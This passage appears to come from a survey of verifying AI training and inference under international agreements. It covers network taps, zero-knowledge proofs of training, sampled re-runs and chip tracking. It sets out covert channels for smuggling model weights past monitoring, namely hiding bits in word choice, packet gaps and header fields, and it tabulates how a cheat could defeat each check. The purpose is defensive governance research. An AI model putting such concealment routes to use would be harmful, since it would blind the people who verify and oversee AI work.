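A state could try to smuggle out the results of secret work in parts of the traffic that normally carry arbitrary numbers, such as the headers of network packets. The device overwrites those parts with random values. Each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two to produce the random values, so neither side controls them. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because a state could otherwise encode a message in the length of the gaps between them.

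The biggest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. As long as re-runs tolerate small rounding differences, a state can hide about 0.1 bits in each token by its choice of words. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day. Exactly repeatable inference would close most of the gap, so the work on rounding matters for taps as well.

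Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. The design assumes that inspectors watch the building for hidden radios and extra cables. It would make the results of secret work harder to export, but a state could still train a forbidden model and use it inside the data centre. Taps on the cables between the chips would help address this problem, and the researchers are preparing a separate paper on them.

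### Proving a training run

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it takes a very large number of steps, each of which changes the weights. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this work by certifying the outcome of training with one pass through the finished model. The proof took 16 to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, after a commitment that took a little over two minutes per billion parameters. This proof cannot show how much computing went into training, which is what a limit on training would restrict.

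Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, combine advance commitments, taps and re-running. Before training starts, the developer publishes

h = H(H(architecture), root of dataset, root of initial weights)

where each root is a Merkle root. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and taps hash the traffic between servers. When an auditor picks a step, the developer re-runs it and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the result fits the committed hashes and the observed traffic. The auditor never sees the model. Because the proof covers only sampled steps and checks the actual floating-point results, it avoids both the cost of proving the whole run and the conversion to whole numbers.

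They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of that cost comes from making the GPUs repeat their results exactly, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. The developer would also have to store the weights from each step, which takes 81 terabytes for 100 steps of a 405-billion-parameter model.

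The researchers think a proof of concept could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten for purpose-built verification chips. That may be optimistic, since they list thirteen open problems. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both are common in leading systems. An interim version would replace the auditor's taps with attested network cards, which would again require trusting a chip maker.

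### Comparing the methods

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-running a sample | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few percent of speed on recent GPUs with well-configured software | Roughly 70–250 times ordinary inference | Small for a small sample, plus a facility that both sides trust | Cheap parts, but no working device yet |
| Secrecy | The TEE hides the model and data from the operator and the verifier | Can hide the weights, but FlashProve reveals the architecture | The facility needs the model and data | Inspectors receive only hashes |
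| Undeclared work | Missed, unless every chip has to report all its work | Missed | Missed, unless inspectors also account for all chip-hours | Can expose unexplained traffic, but not work that stays inside |
| What a cheat must do | Extract a key or corrupt a chip maker | Break the cryptography or find a bug in the checking program | Escape the sample, stay within the tolerance or corrupt the facility | Find another way out of the building or hide data in the answers |

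For the clinic, the best method depends on whether M is public. If it is, re-running x takes very little compute, provided the original software settings and seed are on record. If M is secret, a zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the provider's hardware, but only if the provider served a model whose computations it can prove.

Rival states also face the problem of undeclared work, because no proof about a declared model rules out a second, secret one. Taps and compute accounting can narrow the search within known data centres, but they cannot reveal undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards, because few companies make them and several small sites could train a model together. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to look for any chips missed by the count.
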